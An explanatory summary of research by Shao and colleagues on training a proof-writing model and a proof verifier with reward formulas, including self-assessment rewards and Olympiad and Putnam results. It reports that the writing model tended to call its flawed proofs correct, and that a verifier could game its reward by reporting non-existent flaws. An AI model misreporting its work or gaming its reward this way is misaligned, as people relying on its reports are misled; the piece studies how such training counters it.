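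In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, rewarding a model for good proofs did not make it a reliable judge of its own proofs. They trained one model, a verifier, to score proofs, then used its scores as rewards to train a second model to write them. When they asked the second model to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find mistakes.

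To train the verifier, mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier's reward was

Score reward = 1 − |its score − the experts' score|

A verifier could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while reporting flaws that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the reported problems were real, and multiplied the reward by that model's rating. The second model's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

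They then rewarded the writing model for assessing itself honestly. If the reply follows the required format,

Reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is the score reward multiplied by the rating of the analysis. If that rating is 1, these are the possible rewards for a perfect proof and a fatally flawed one:

| Proof | Score the model gives itself | Reward |
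|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1.00 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |

A model that can't find a valid proof gets a higher reward for reporting the failure than for claiming success, but a valid proof always gets a higher reward than a reported failure. So the best strategy is to find and fix as many mistakes as possible before finishing.

After this training, the model's own scores helped it choose among its proofs. On problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, Shao and colleagues had it make 32 separate attempts at each problem and pick the one it scored highest. The chosen proofs were much better than the average attempt. The verifier graded the proofs for this comparison, so the result could partly reflect errors that the two models shared.

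Human experts graded the competition results. With extensive computation, the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. On the problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified real flaws in its own proofs. A large model can therefore learn to judge its own work when its reward depends on it. Shao and colleagues don't report how accurately it judged its proofs before this training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.
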